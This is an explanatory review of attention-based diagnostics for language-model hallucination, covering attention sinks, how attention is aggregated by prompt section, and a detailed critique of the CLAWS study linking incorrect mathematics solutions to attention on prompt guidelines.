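# Do language models hallucinate because they over-attend to parts of the prompt? What attention-based diagnostics show

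## Attention, prompt sections and hallucination

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It sometimes hallucinates, producing output that is false or that the input does not support, and researchers still disagree about why. One proposed cause involves attention, the computation through which a model combines information from different places in its input. *CLAWS* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and incorrect solutions from five mathematics models. The models gave relatively more attention to the guidelines in the prompt when they produced incorrect solutions, and the paper suggests that a model may hallucinate because it over-focuses on one section of its input. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what attention weights are and on what a study counts as a hallucination.

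### Tokens, heads and layers

A tokenizer cuts the model's input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two models it describes. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends that token to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text, so the input to each step includes everything the model has generated so far.

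Attention is the part of this computation in which information passes from one token to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, around a unit called the attention head. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key of every token up to that point by taking their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add), and so obtains one score per token. The value vector is the content that a token contributes if the head gives it weight. For the current position i and a token j at or before it:

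aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Both sums run over all tokens up to position i, because a mask removes later ones. The first line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The second line is the head's output, the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the model becomes hard to train.

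The table shows the effect of the sum-to-one rule on three tokens. The exponentials are the terms exp(q · k / √d) from the formula, with values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Token | Exponential, before | Weight, before | Exponential, after | Weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 13 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |

Only B's score has changed, yet the weights of A and C have halved. The weights alone don't show whether B's score rose or the scores of A and C fell. The same ambiguity affects any claim that a model "over-attends" to part of its prompt, since the same weights could reflect too little attention to everything else.

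The weights also leave out the size of the value vectors. Suppose the values in the "before" case are single numbers, with 0.1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. The output is then 0.06 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.16, so token A contributes the least even though it has the largest weight.

A Transformer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and therefore its own attention weights. Each layer combines these heads with a small network that processes each position separately, and each layer works on the output of the one below. The 2017 model had 8 heads in each attention block. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,024 heads in total for Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model common in hallucination research, and 1,600 for the 13B version. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, or 2,304. Saying that a model "attends to the problem" therefore summarizes thousands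 of separate distributions, one per head for every token it generates.

A prompt section is a part of the input with one function, such as a system prompt, a document or a question. The *CLAWS* prompt has four sections: guidelines on when two solutions count as different, a problem, reference solutions, and an instruction to write a new solution. The attention formula has no term for sections, so researchers draw the boundaries themselves and then add up or average the attention weights inside them.

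A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. An encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a connector maps those vectors into the space of the text tokens. The model then processes image and text tokens as one sequence, as *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The image is therefore another section of the prompt, and it competes with the text for the same total attention weight of one.

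### Attention sinks

Attention is spread very unevenly across tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that heads in several models gave much of their weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were. They named these tokens attention sinks. When they let Llama-2-13B use only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing the four opening tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their meaning can hardly be what matters.

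Xiao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the current position. The surplus goes to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence token in a typical prompt. They also examined one head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. At other times, the head puts its weight on the first token, which has the smallest value vector, so it adds close to nothing to the computation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small value vectors for the first token.

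For this reason, Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and carries little information. In vision-language models, patches of plain background often fit that description. Some sinks do affect the output, however. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on sink measurements and found that it relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors.

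This complicates the over-focusing hypothesis. A section at the start of the prompt may receive a lot of attention because of its position, and much of that attention may transfer no content.

Attention works somewhat differently in newer architectures. According to OpenAI, each head in the gpt-oss models has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one. The layers also alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, so in every other layer, a prompt section outside the window receives no weight.

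### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for at least three kinds of error. A factual error is a false statement about the world. A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support. Chuang and colleagues study the case in which the input contains the correct facts but the model's summary or answer still gets them wrong. The third kind is wrong reasoning, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as output that looks logically valid but contains incorrect deductions, unjustified steps or misused premises, sometimes with a plausible final answer.

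*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination by whether an answer is consistent with the training data or the input, rather than by whether it is true. In one of its examples, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo. The answer is out of date and so false, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a document states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a study of attention patterns, objects on similar grounds to the usual division between factuality and faithfulness to the input, arguing that this division confuses the source of an error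 with the standard for judging it.

Labelling rules vary as much as definitions do. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported spans in each answer, and a check on 70 summaries found 97% agreement with human judgment. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the RAGTruth benchmark, which has word-level labels. *CLAWS* labels each solution as a whole and counts it as "hallucinated" if two judge models did not judge it correct, so an invented theorem and a slip in arithmetic get the same label.

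*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what the figure measures when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". A difference in attention is similarly hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error was studied. When a model misreports a document, the right answer is at an identifiable place in the prompt, so researchers can check whether the attention heads gave that place any weight. When a model makes a factual error without a document, there is no such place to check. In a failed proof, the fault may lie in a line the model wrote itself, several hundred tokens after the prompt ended. A finding about attention in one of these settings need not apply to the others.

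The 2026 audit also proposes a test that can help identify which errors the prompt might explain. The test repeats each failed question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. The audit calls an error a semantic illusion if any version produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. Excess attention to part of the prompt could plausibly explain semantic illusions, since the model can evidently do better with a different prompt. It is unlikely to explain confabulations, because if the model lacks the knowledge, shifting its attention within the prompt will not supply it.

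### Three claims

The over-focusing hypothesis combines three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that attention to some section of the prompt differs between hallucinated and correct outputs. To test it, researchers label outputs as hallucinated or correct, compute the attention to each section, and compare the two groups' averages. The main risk is that the groups also differ in other ways. For example, hard problems may have longer statements and also produce more errors, so a difference in attention might only reflect length. Sampling many answers to the same prompt and comparing the correct ones with the incorrect ones removes most of this problem.

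A stronger claim is that the difference predicts hallucination in new cases. Two averages can differ reliably over thousands of outputs even when the individual values overlap too much to classify any single output. A test of prediction therefore fits a detector on some labelled outputs and scores it on held-out ones. Binkowski and colleagues do this by splitting their data into five parts and holding out each in turn. A harder test applies the detector to a different task or model.

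The usual measure of such detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated output higher than a random correct one. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated outputs the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated output has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers report the AUROC multiplied by 100.

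AUROC is harder to inflate than plain accuracy. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, *CLAWS* labels 917 of 1,206 solutions by the model Mathstral as hallucinated. A detector that flagged all 1,206 would be right 76% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because every hallucinated solution would tie with every non-hallucinated one, and a tie counts as half.

Even a very good detector does not establish the strongest claim, that the extra attention causes the hallucination. A difficult problem might lead a model both to put more weight on the guidelines and to get the answer wrong, without one causing the other. The error could also change the attention. Each generated token joins the input, so a mistake in the second line of a solution can alter the attention at every later step, and an average over the whole solution would then partly reflect the effects of the error.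 Binkowski and colleagues report a link between sinks and the size of head outputs, but they write that it "does not imply direct causality" and call for interventional studies.

An interventional study changes the prompt or the model's computation and counts the errors that follow. Researchers can shorten or delete a prompt section, though this also changes the information available to the model. They can also alter the attention weights directly, or carry out head ablation, which replaces a head's output with an uninformative value. Changing the weights tests the hypothesis most directly, but because the weights must sum to one, any weight taken from the guidelines goes to other tokens. If errors then fall, the cause might be the extra weight on the problem statement. A convincing experiment would need a comparison in which the problem statement gains the same amount of weight from some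 other section.

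## How attention is measured and drawn by prompt section

A model with 1,024 heads that reads a 580-token prompt and writes a 400-token solution computes about 320 million attention weights. To state how much attention the guidelines received, a researcher has to reduce these weights to a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and the choice can change which section appears to have received the most attention.

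### From attention weights to one number per section

The simplest measure is attention mass, the sum of the weights one head places on all the tokens in a section at one generation step. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the input of two vision-language models into system prompt, image, question and the answer so far. Every token belongs to exactly one section, so a head's four masses sum to one at each step.

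Mass favours long sections, because they have more weights to add up. Dividing by the number of tokens gives per-token attention, which removes that advantage but leaves tiny numbers with no fixed total. Some researchers therefore rescale them into attention shares. For a section s with nₛ tokens:

mass: mₛ = Σⱼ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in s

per-token attention: pₛ = mₛ / nₛ

share: pₛ / Σᵤ pᵤ, summed over all sections u

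If the guidelines have a share of 30%, their average attention per token is 30% of the sum of the averages for all sections. This can differ from the percentage of total attention they receive, because sections vary in length. In *CLAWS*, Kim and colleagues use shares for the four sections of the prompt and the response, which they treat as a fifth section. The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues is the same calculation with only two sections, the context and the text generated so far.

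*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect contextual hallucinations using only the attention on the supplied passage. It leaves out the system prompt and the question because a measure that covers the whole prompt may be less robust when the input changes.

Each head yields its own numbers, so researchers also have to choose which heads and layers to use. Kim and colleagues average all the heads in the last layer. They tried earlier layers in two of their models, and detection barely changed. For DeepSeek-Math, AUROC stayed between 60.2 and 62.1 on a 100-point scale. But two layers can separate the classes equally well while ranking the prompt sections differently, so this result doesn't show which section gets the extra attention.

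In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ranked all of a model's attention heads (5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B) by how far their attention shares for factual answers diverged from those for hallucinated ones. A small group of top-ranked heads accounted for most of the difference.

Averaging over all heads can hide such a group. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention mass on the image over every head for 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. The two classes largely overlapped. They also built a score from individual heads, multiplying each head's mass on the system prompt by how widely its attention was spread over the image. This score had an AUROC of 0.785 with all heads and 0.818 with the 32 most informative heads. Both figures are probably too high, because Yu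 and colleagues weighted the heads using the same outputs that they then scored.

The order of the steps also affects the result. Kim and colleagues average over heads and compute shares at the end, whereas Mi and colleagues compute shares for each head and response token and then average. Averaging before computing shares gives some heads much more influence than others. A head that puts all its weight on a 20-token instruction has a per-token attention of 1/20 = 0.05 there, while a head that puts all its weight on a 400-token response has 1/400 = 0.0025, so the second head has a twentieth of the first's influence on the average. Computing each head's shares first gives the two heads equal influence.

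Studies also differ in which output position they measure attention from. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, a model produces each response token from the query at the preceding position, so the weights that led to a token belong to that position. Matys and colleagues instead use the weights from one step later. They argue that the earlier weights are the same whichever token the model picks, so only the later weights can reflect the choice. A shift of one position hardly affects an average over 400 tokens, but it matters when a study labels individual tokens as hallucinated.

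Studies also differ in how they pool attention across tokens, which matters because a long average can blur a brief effect and a maximum can miss a sustained one. Matys and colleagues average over overlapping windows of eight tokens. Yu and colleagues compared the last position alone with the last 32, and attention mass on the system prompt separated their classes better at the single position (AUROC 0.823 against 0.763). *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measured how far each head's attention was from uniform and, in contrast, did better with an average over the whole answer. Taking the maximum instead lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795 on trivia questions.

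Averaging over a whole response is further complicated because the response grows as the model writes it. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) defines the lookback ratio with the number of tokens generated so far as the divisor. Kim and colleagues pad every step to the final length and divide by all the response tokens, including those not yet generated. If the padding is zeros and each existing token draws a steady weight, this roughly halves the response's per-token attention, and the other four shares rise accordingly.

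### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one response to a prompt with four sections, with attention mass averaged over heads and steps. The guidelines receive a mass of 0.40, of which 0.35 goes to the first token.

| Section | Tokens | Mass | Per-token attention | Share | Share without the first token | Share with an 800-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
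| Guidelines | 200 | 0.40 | 0.00200 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| Problem | 60 | 0.06 | 0.00100 | 15.7% | 21.7% | 17.0% |
| Reference solutions | 300 | 0.12 | 0.00040 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Instruction | 20 | 0.04 | 0.00200 | 31.5% | 43.5% | 34.0% |
| Response | 400 | 0.38 | 0.00095 | 15.0% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

The per-token values add up to 0.00635, so the guidelines' share is 0.00200 / 0.00635, or 31.5%. The instruction has a tenth of the guidelines' mass but is also a tenth as long, so its share is the same. The response has nearly as much mass as the guidelines but less than half their share.

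The guidelines open the prompt, so their first token is probably an attention sink. Excluding that token leaves the section with a mass of 0.05 over 199 tokens, or about 0.00025 per token, and lowers its share to 5.5%. The guidelines drop from joint first place to last, and every other section's share rises by more than a third even though its attention weights haven't changed.

A sink can produce a difference between classes in the same way. Suppose that in incorrect solutions the first token drew another 0.05 of attention mass, all of it from the response. The guidelines' share would rise from 31.5% to 34.7%, even though the weights on the other 199 guideline tokens did not change.

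Output length has a similar effect. If the response is 800 tokens long and all five masses stay the same, the response's per-token attention halves and the guidelines' share rises to 34.0%. A study in which correct solutions averaged 400 tokens and incorrect ones 800 could then report that the model attends more to the guidelines when it fails, even though the whole effect would come from dividing by response length.

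In practice, the masses change too. Matys and colleagues point out that the mass on a passage falls as the output grows, because the model spreads its attention over more tokens. To allow for this, they give their classifier an extra feature, the passage's length as a percentage of the total input at each step. Under perfectly uniform attention at the last step, doubling the response in the example would cut the guidelines' mass from 20.4% to 14.5% and leave their share at 20%. But shares are not a general remedy, because in the table the mass stays the same and the share rises. So sinks and output length can both change a section's share with no change in how the model uses its content.

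Real prompts have the same problem. The *CLAWS* prompt begins with the guidelines, and Kim and colleagues assign every token to some section. Yu and colleagues count everything before the image as the system prompt, so that section includes the first token of the input. Leng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept noticeable attention mass on its default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which has almost no bearing on the task. They compare this to an attention sink. Their other model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had no default system prompt, so its attention mass on that section was necessarily zero.

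### What the pictures show and hide

A token heatmap shows attention weights with the least processing. It has a row for each generated token, a column for each earlier token, and a colour for each weight, usually for one head on one example. Attention sinks make these maps hard to read. In the worked example, the first token has about 1,400 times the weight of an average token in the rest of the guidelines, so everything except the sink looks blank on a linear colour scale. Using a logarithmic scale or cropping the first column fixes this, but either one also changes which connections look strong.

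Heatmaps also depend heavily on which example the researcher chose. Yu and colleagues show attention maps over the image for four heads, each at a single step of a single sample, and they picked heads with high scores on their own risk measure. The maps illustrate what such a head does, but they can't show how common the pattern is among heads or outputs. Each map comes with a bar for the total attention mass on the system prompt, which a map of the image alone would leave out.

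Bar charts and radar charts compare the classes, with one bar or axis per section and one colour or outline per class. They show averages and hide the spread within each class unless the author adds error bars. Two classes with mean shares of 31.5% and 34.0% might both contain individual responses anywhere between 20% and 45%. Because the shares have a fixed total, a rise in one forces a fall elsewhere, so a chart that seems to show both more attention to the guidelines and less to the response may reflect only one change. Radar charts also distort the comparison, because the enclosed area grows roughly with the square of the values and its shape depends on the order of the axes.

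Rescaling a chart's axis can hide the absolute size of a difference. Kim and colleagues normalise the values in their class charts and clip them to a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for visual clarity. Suppose a chart maps the lowest value to 0.1 and the highest to 0.9. If three classes had guideline shares of 31.0%, 31.2% and 31.4%, it would plot them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the same positions as shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. Readers could see the order of the classes but not whether the gaps are large enough to matter.

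Line charts show how attention changes during generation, which bar charts average out. Leng and colleagues plot the attention mass on each section at every generation step, and in both of their models the image loses mass while the answer gains it. A second set of plots, with layers on one axis and steps on the other, shows the same shift throughout the network. These plots are for individual inputs, such as a symbolic mathematics problem, so they don't show how much the curves vary between inputs.

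A layer-by-head map is probably the most informative way to compare hallucinated and correct outputs. Each cell stands for one head, and its colour shows the head's average value on an attention measure in hallucinated outputs minus its average in correct ones. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) draw such maps in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* for several measures, including self-attention, the weight that a token gives to itself. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads had higher self-attention when the answer was hallucinated. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most heads had lower self-attention, and the differences were less statistically significant. The direction can also vary between heads within one model. If half of them go up by 0.02 and half go down by 0.02, the average over heads shows no change.

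Jalilifard and colleagues also map p-values from a Mann–Whitney test for each head, which checks whether values in one class tend to be higher than in the other. Both kinds of map are needed because a map of differences shows the size of an effect but not its reliability, and with thousands of answers even a negligible difference can produce a very small p-value. Testing so many heads can also produce false positives. If the classes did not differ, about 51 of Mistral's 1,024 heads would still be expected to pass a 5% threshold, as would about 205 of Qwen3-32B's 4,096. Scattered coloured cells are therefore weak evidence unless the researcher corrects for multiple tests or finds the same heads in new data.

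### Comparing designs that use named sections

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have made quite different choices, as the table shows.

| Study | Sections | Measure | Heads and layers | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matys and colleagues | Supplied passage only | Mass, among others | Each head separately | Windows of 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Guidelines, problem, reference solutions, instruction, response | Share | Last layer, heads averaged | All, averaged |
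| Leng and colleagues | System prompt, image, question, answer | Mass | Heads averaged, with layers pooled or separate | Each step separately |
| Mi and colleagues | System prompt, question, response trigger, response | Share | Each head separately | All, averaged |
| Yu and colleagues | System prompt, image, text | Mass | Each head separately, or all averaged | Last position, or last 32 |

Even sections with the same name may not be comparable. The "system prompt" in Mi and colleagues' study is a task instruction, "Answer the question concisely", whereas in Leng and colleagues' study it is a stock greeting that the chat template inserts. Sections also differ in length. Mi and colleagues' response trigger is just the "A:" before the answer, so dividing by its length inflates its share, much as it did for the instruction in the worked example.

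Mi and colleagues' second design avoids part of the length problem. They ask the model whether its own answer is factual, split that prompt into six sections, and measure attention only from the model's "Yes" or "No" reply. The output always has the same length, so output length can't create a difference between classes. But the answer being judged is now part of the prompt, and its length still varies.

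Some studies record more than one number per section. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) also divides the output into segments and measures how much attention each output segment gives to each source segment. This could show, for example, whether a model attends to the guidelines only while writing the opening lines of a solution. Frasca and colleagues don't use section averages. They treat tokens as points in a graph, label the links between them with the attention weights from every layer and head, and train a neural network on the graph. This keeps far more detail, but it only separates the prompt from the response, so it reveals little about attention to the guidelines in particular.

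### What a class comparison should report

The most important comparison is between correct and incorrect solutions to the same prompt, because it holds the problem's difficulty fixed. Kim and colleagues sampled 20 solutions for each prompt, which makes this comparison possible. For each prompt that produced both kinds of solution, a researcher can subtract the average attention share in the correct ones from the average in the incorrect ones, then average the differences over prompts. This excludes prompts whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the result describes only problems that the model solves some of the time.

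Other studies use different matched comparisons. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) compares real and hallucinated objects within the same image caption, which holds the image, the prompt and the caption's total length fixed. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* compares attention under a clean prompt and an altered version of it. The paper also notes that the altered prompt changes the value vectors, so a shift in attention is only one of the reasons the output might drift.

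Error bars should reflect the number of separate prompts. Twenty solutions to one problem share its wording and difficulty, so they provide much less information than 20 solutions to different problems. *CLAWS* draws its reference set from 29 problems, so error bars that treated every solution as independent would be far too narrow. Resampling whole problems would give more accurate error bars.

Responses to matched prompts can still differ in length. Measuring only the first 100 tokens of every solution guards against this, and also leaves out many of the steps that come after a mistake. Van Dijk used another check that needs little compute, testing whether prompt length, output length or the number of digits in an answer could predict correctness without attention data. On the trivia questions, each performed near chance or weakly predicted the opposite outcome. If output length alone separated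 correct from incorrect solutions about as well as the guidelines' share of attention did, there would be little reason to think that the share measured focus.

The report should also include results for individual heads, with and without the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Researchers should select heads using one set of outputs and test them on another. If the extra attention to the guidelines is concentrated in a few heads and remains when the first token is excluded, those heads are natural targets for an experiment that changes their attention directly. If it disappears when the first token is excluded, the difference may have little to do with the guidelines.

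## The mathematics study that linked hallucination to the guideline section

The over-focusing hypothesis comes from a paper about creativity that Kim and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They wanted to identify creative solutions to mathematics problems without paying experts to read them all. They conjectured that the kind of solution a model writes depends on which parts of the prompt it attends to, and built a detector called CLAWS on that idea. Because a novel method is of little use if it gives the wrong answer, they sorted solutions into three classes: hallucinated, creative and typical. The finding about the guideline section comes from comparing attention across these classes and takes up only a few sentences of the paper.

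### Prompts, models and labels

The prompt comes from *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CreativeMath benchmark. It opens with guidelines that give five criteria for calling two solutions different, such as that they use fundamentally different methods, like algebra and geometry, or that one is much simpler than the other. The guidelines don't help solve the problem, which comes next. In the example that Kim and colleagues print, the problem asks for the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴. One or more correct solutions written by people follow, and in this example they factor the expression as a difference of squares. The prompt ends with an instruction to write a solution that differs from the ones given.

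So the model has correct worked solutions in its prompt, and because these normally include the final answer, it could avoid most errors by copying it. Even so, in the set that Kim and colleagues used for their attention charts, the share of incorrect solutions ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5-Math to 73% for OREAL. In this respect, the task is more like contextual hallucination than an ordinary mathematics test.

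The other three models were DeepSeek-Math, Mathstral and OpenMath2. All five specialise in mathematics and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also tried three general-purpose models of 8 to 16 billion parameters but dropped them because they were too weak at finding new solutions or too large to study. They varied the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each token is) by model, from 0.25 for Mathstral to 1.0 for OpenMath2, and capped every solution at 1,023 tokens.

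Kim and colleagues used 29 CreativeMath problems as a reference set to establish what attention looks like in each class. At 20 solutions per prompt, 29 prompts would give 580 solutions, but the reference set has between 1,706 and 1,811 per model, so each problem seems to appear in about three prompts with different numbers of worked solutions. The other 371 CreativeMath problems form the test set, with at most two worked solutions per prompt. An extended test used problems from *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of 5,409 problems from US national competitions. Kim and colleagues removed duplicates, proof-based problems and very long ones, which left 4,545, and scored the detector separately on three contest families: A(J)HSME, AMC and the harder AIME.

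Two other language models, o4-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, labelled the solutions. Each was given the problem, the worked reference solutions and the new solution, and judged whether the new one "leads to the same results as the reference solutions". Any solution that did not get a yes from both was labelled "hallucinated". The label therefore means roughly that a solution did not demonstrably reach the right answer, which includes solutions that stopped before reaching a result. A solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer could avoid the label.

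The judges then decided whether each correct solution used a new method. A solution was labelled creative if at least one judge said yes, and typical otherwise. One judge called a solution creative because it used the Lifting the Exponent Lemma where the worked solutions had used a difference of squares. The judges agreed well on novelty, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.741 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But two judges can share a bias, and no human graded the 46,528 solutions. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that model judges of creativity gave inconsistent verdicts after minor changes to their prompts and favoured particular labels. These problems mostly affect the distinction between creative and typical solutions. The distinction between hallucinated and correct solutions is more reliable, because comparing two final answers is much easier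 than judging originality.

### The difference in attention

Kim and colleagues averaged the five last-layer attention shares within each class of solution. In the main chart, which shows Qwen, hallucinated solutions had relatively high shares for the guidelines and the problem, while typical solutions had relatively high shares for the worked solutions, the instruction and the response. Creative solutions fell in between.

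The appendix charts for the other four models all show more attention to the guidelines in incorrect solutions than in correct ones, but the pattern for the other sections varies by model. From this, Kim and colleagues suggest that models may hallucinate because of "over-focusing on a part of the input prompt". They don't develop the idea further, and their conference slides leave it out. The slides describe the attention calculation as measuring how much "influence" each section has on the response, which assumes that attention is the same as influence.

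Agreement among five models is the best evidence in the paper that the difference is real. If each model were equally likely to show a difference in either direction, all five would agree one time in 16. However, the results were not independent, because all five models worked on the same 29 problems under the same guidelines. An oddity in that small set of problems could push them all in the same direction. The size of the difference is also unknown, because Kim and colleagues rescaled the charts and gave no table of the shares.

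"Over-focusing" is also only one description of the Qwen chart. Because the shares sum to one, we could just as accurately say that the model gets problems wrong when it attends too little to the worked solutions. That description seems at least as natural, since the worked solutions contain the answer and the guidelines don't.

### How well the shares detect errors

The detector uses a small neural network to turn a solution's five shares into a few other numbers. It averages these numbers over each class in the reference set to get that class's centre, or prototype, then assigns each new solution to the class with the nearest centre. For hallucination detection, Kim and colleagues merged the creative and typical classes, leaving only hallucinated and correct.

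The appendix also has results for classifiers trained on the same five shares. The table gives AUROC on a 100-point scale for the prototype method and for the simplest trained network.

| Model | Reference solutions labelled hallucinated | Prototype, test set | Prototype, AIME | Trained network, test set | Trained network, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 50% | 67.78 | 58.68 | 78.35 | 62.70 |
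| Mathstral | 66% | 69.30 | 50.59 | 76.46 | 65.42 |
| OpenMath2 | 51% | 65.05 | 58.47 | 78.66 | 63.52 |
| OREAL | 73% | 59.87 | 51.22 | 66.93 | 50.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37% | 53.35 | 47.82 | 74.80 | 54.39 |

With prototypes, Qwen scores barely above chance, although the main text uses Qwen's chart to illustrate the finding. On AIME, three of the five models score within about two points of 50, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "clear discrimination" on that contest.

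The trained network does much better on the test set, including for Qwen. So the shares carry information about errors in Qwen's solutions, but the prototype method misses most of it. Two other kinds of trained classifier, one based on decision trees and one on an ensemble of small networks, scored between 62 and 77 on the test set. These results support the claim that attention shares predict errors on similar problems. They don't show how much the guidelines' share contributes to the predictions, because every classifier was given all five shares.

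The prototype scores probably measure a different quantity from the others. Several rival methods in the same comparison score exactly 50.00, which happens when a method puts every solution in one class and AUROC is computed from only yes-or-no verdicts. Computed this way, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate for hallucinated solutions and the pass rate for correct ones. If so, DeepSeek's 67.78 means the detector was right about two thirds of the time, averaged over the two classes.

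This affects the paper's claim that CLAWS is overwhelmingly better than earlier detectors. One rival, window entropy, measures the model's uncertainty about its next token in the stretch of a solution where that uncertainty was highest. For DeepSeek it scores 50.00 in the main comparison but 65.76 when the trained network uses it. Because the signal is a single number, the network can do little more than rescale it, so the lower score was evidently due to the cut-off, which Kim and colleagues chose on the reference set. When the trained network uses each signal separately, the attention shares still score highest on the test set for all five models, by 11 points over the next best signal for DeepSeek and by less than 2 for Qwen. On AIME, plain perplexity beats them for Qwen, 65.82 to 54.39.

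Some of the figures also need caution. Kim and colleagues ran the prototype method and the trained network with 20 random seeds each and reported the best result. They don't say which data they used to choose it, and if it was the test data, the scores are too high. In the main comparison for Qwen, the AMC scores of all five rival methods are identical to their test-set scores, presumably because of a copying error.

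### Leaving out one section at a time

If paying too much attention to the guidelines distinguishes incorrect solutions, a detector should perform worse without the guideline share. Kim and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek with the prototype method and all three classes. They removed shares from the detector's input and left the prompt unchanged. This is clear because the removable sections include the response, which isn't part of the prompt. The main score is weighted F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the detector's predictions for a class that are correct) with recall (the fraction of the class's members it finds) and gives larger classes more weight.

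| Share removed | Weighted F1, test set | AUROC, test set | Weighted F1, AIME | Weighted F1, A(J)HSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.66 | 62.09 | 56.90 | 38.82 |
| Guidelines | 58.59 | 62.12 | 55.88 | 37.85 |
| Problem | 58.81 | 62.21 | 53.33 | 39.92 |
| Worked solutions | 50.01 | 59.15 | 54.92 | 40.49 |
| Instruction | 54.68 | 61.64 | 51.37 | 40.10 |
| Response | 58.39 | 61.58 | 54.01 | 34.25 |

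Removing the guideline share barely changes the detector's score on the test set and lowers it by about one point on the other two. Removing the share for the worked solutions lowers the test-set score by almost nine points. At first sight, the detector seems to rely heavily on the worked solutions and hardly at all on the guidelines.

The result is much harder to interpret because the five shares sum to one, so any four of them determine the fifth. If the problem, worked solutions, instruction and response have shares of 15.7%, 6.3%, 31.5% and 15.0%, the guidelines must have the remaining 31.5%. A detector without the guideline share could still calculate it from the other four, so removing it should barely change the score, whether or not the guidelines matter.

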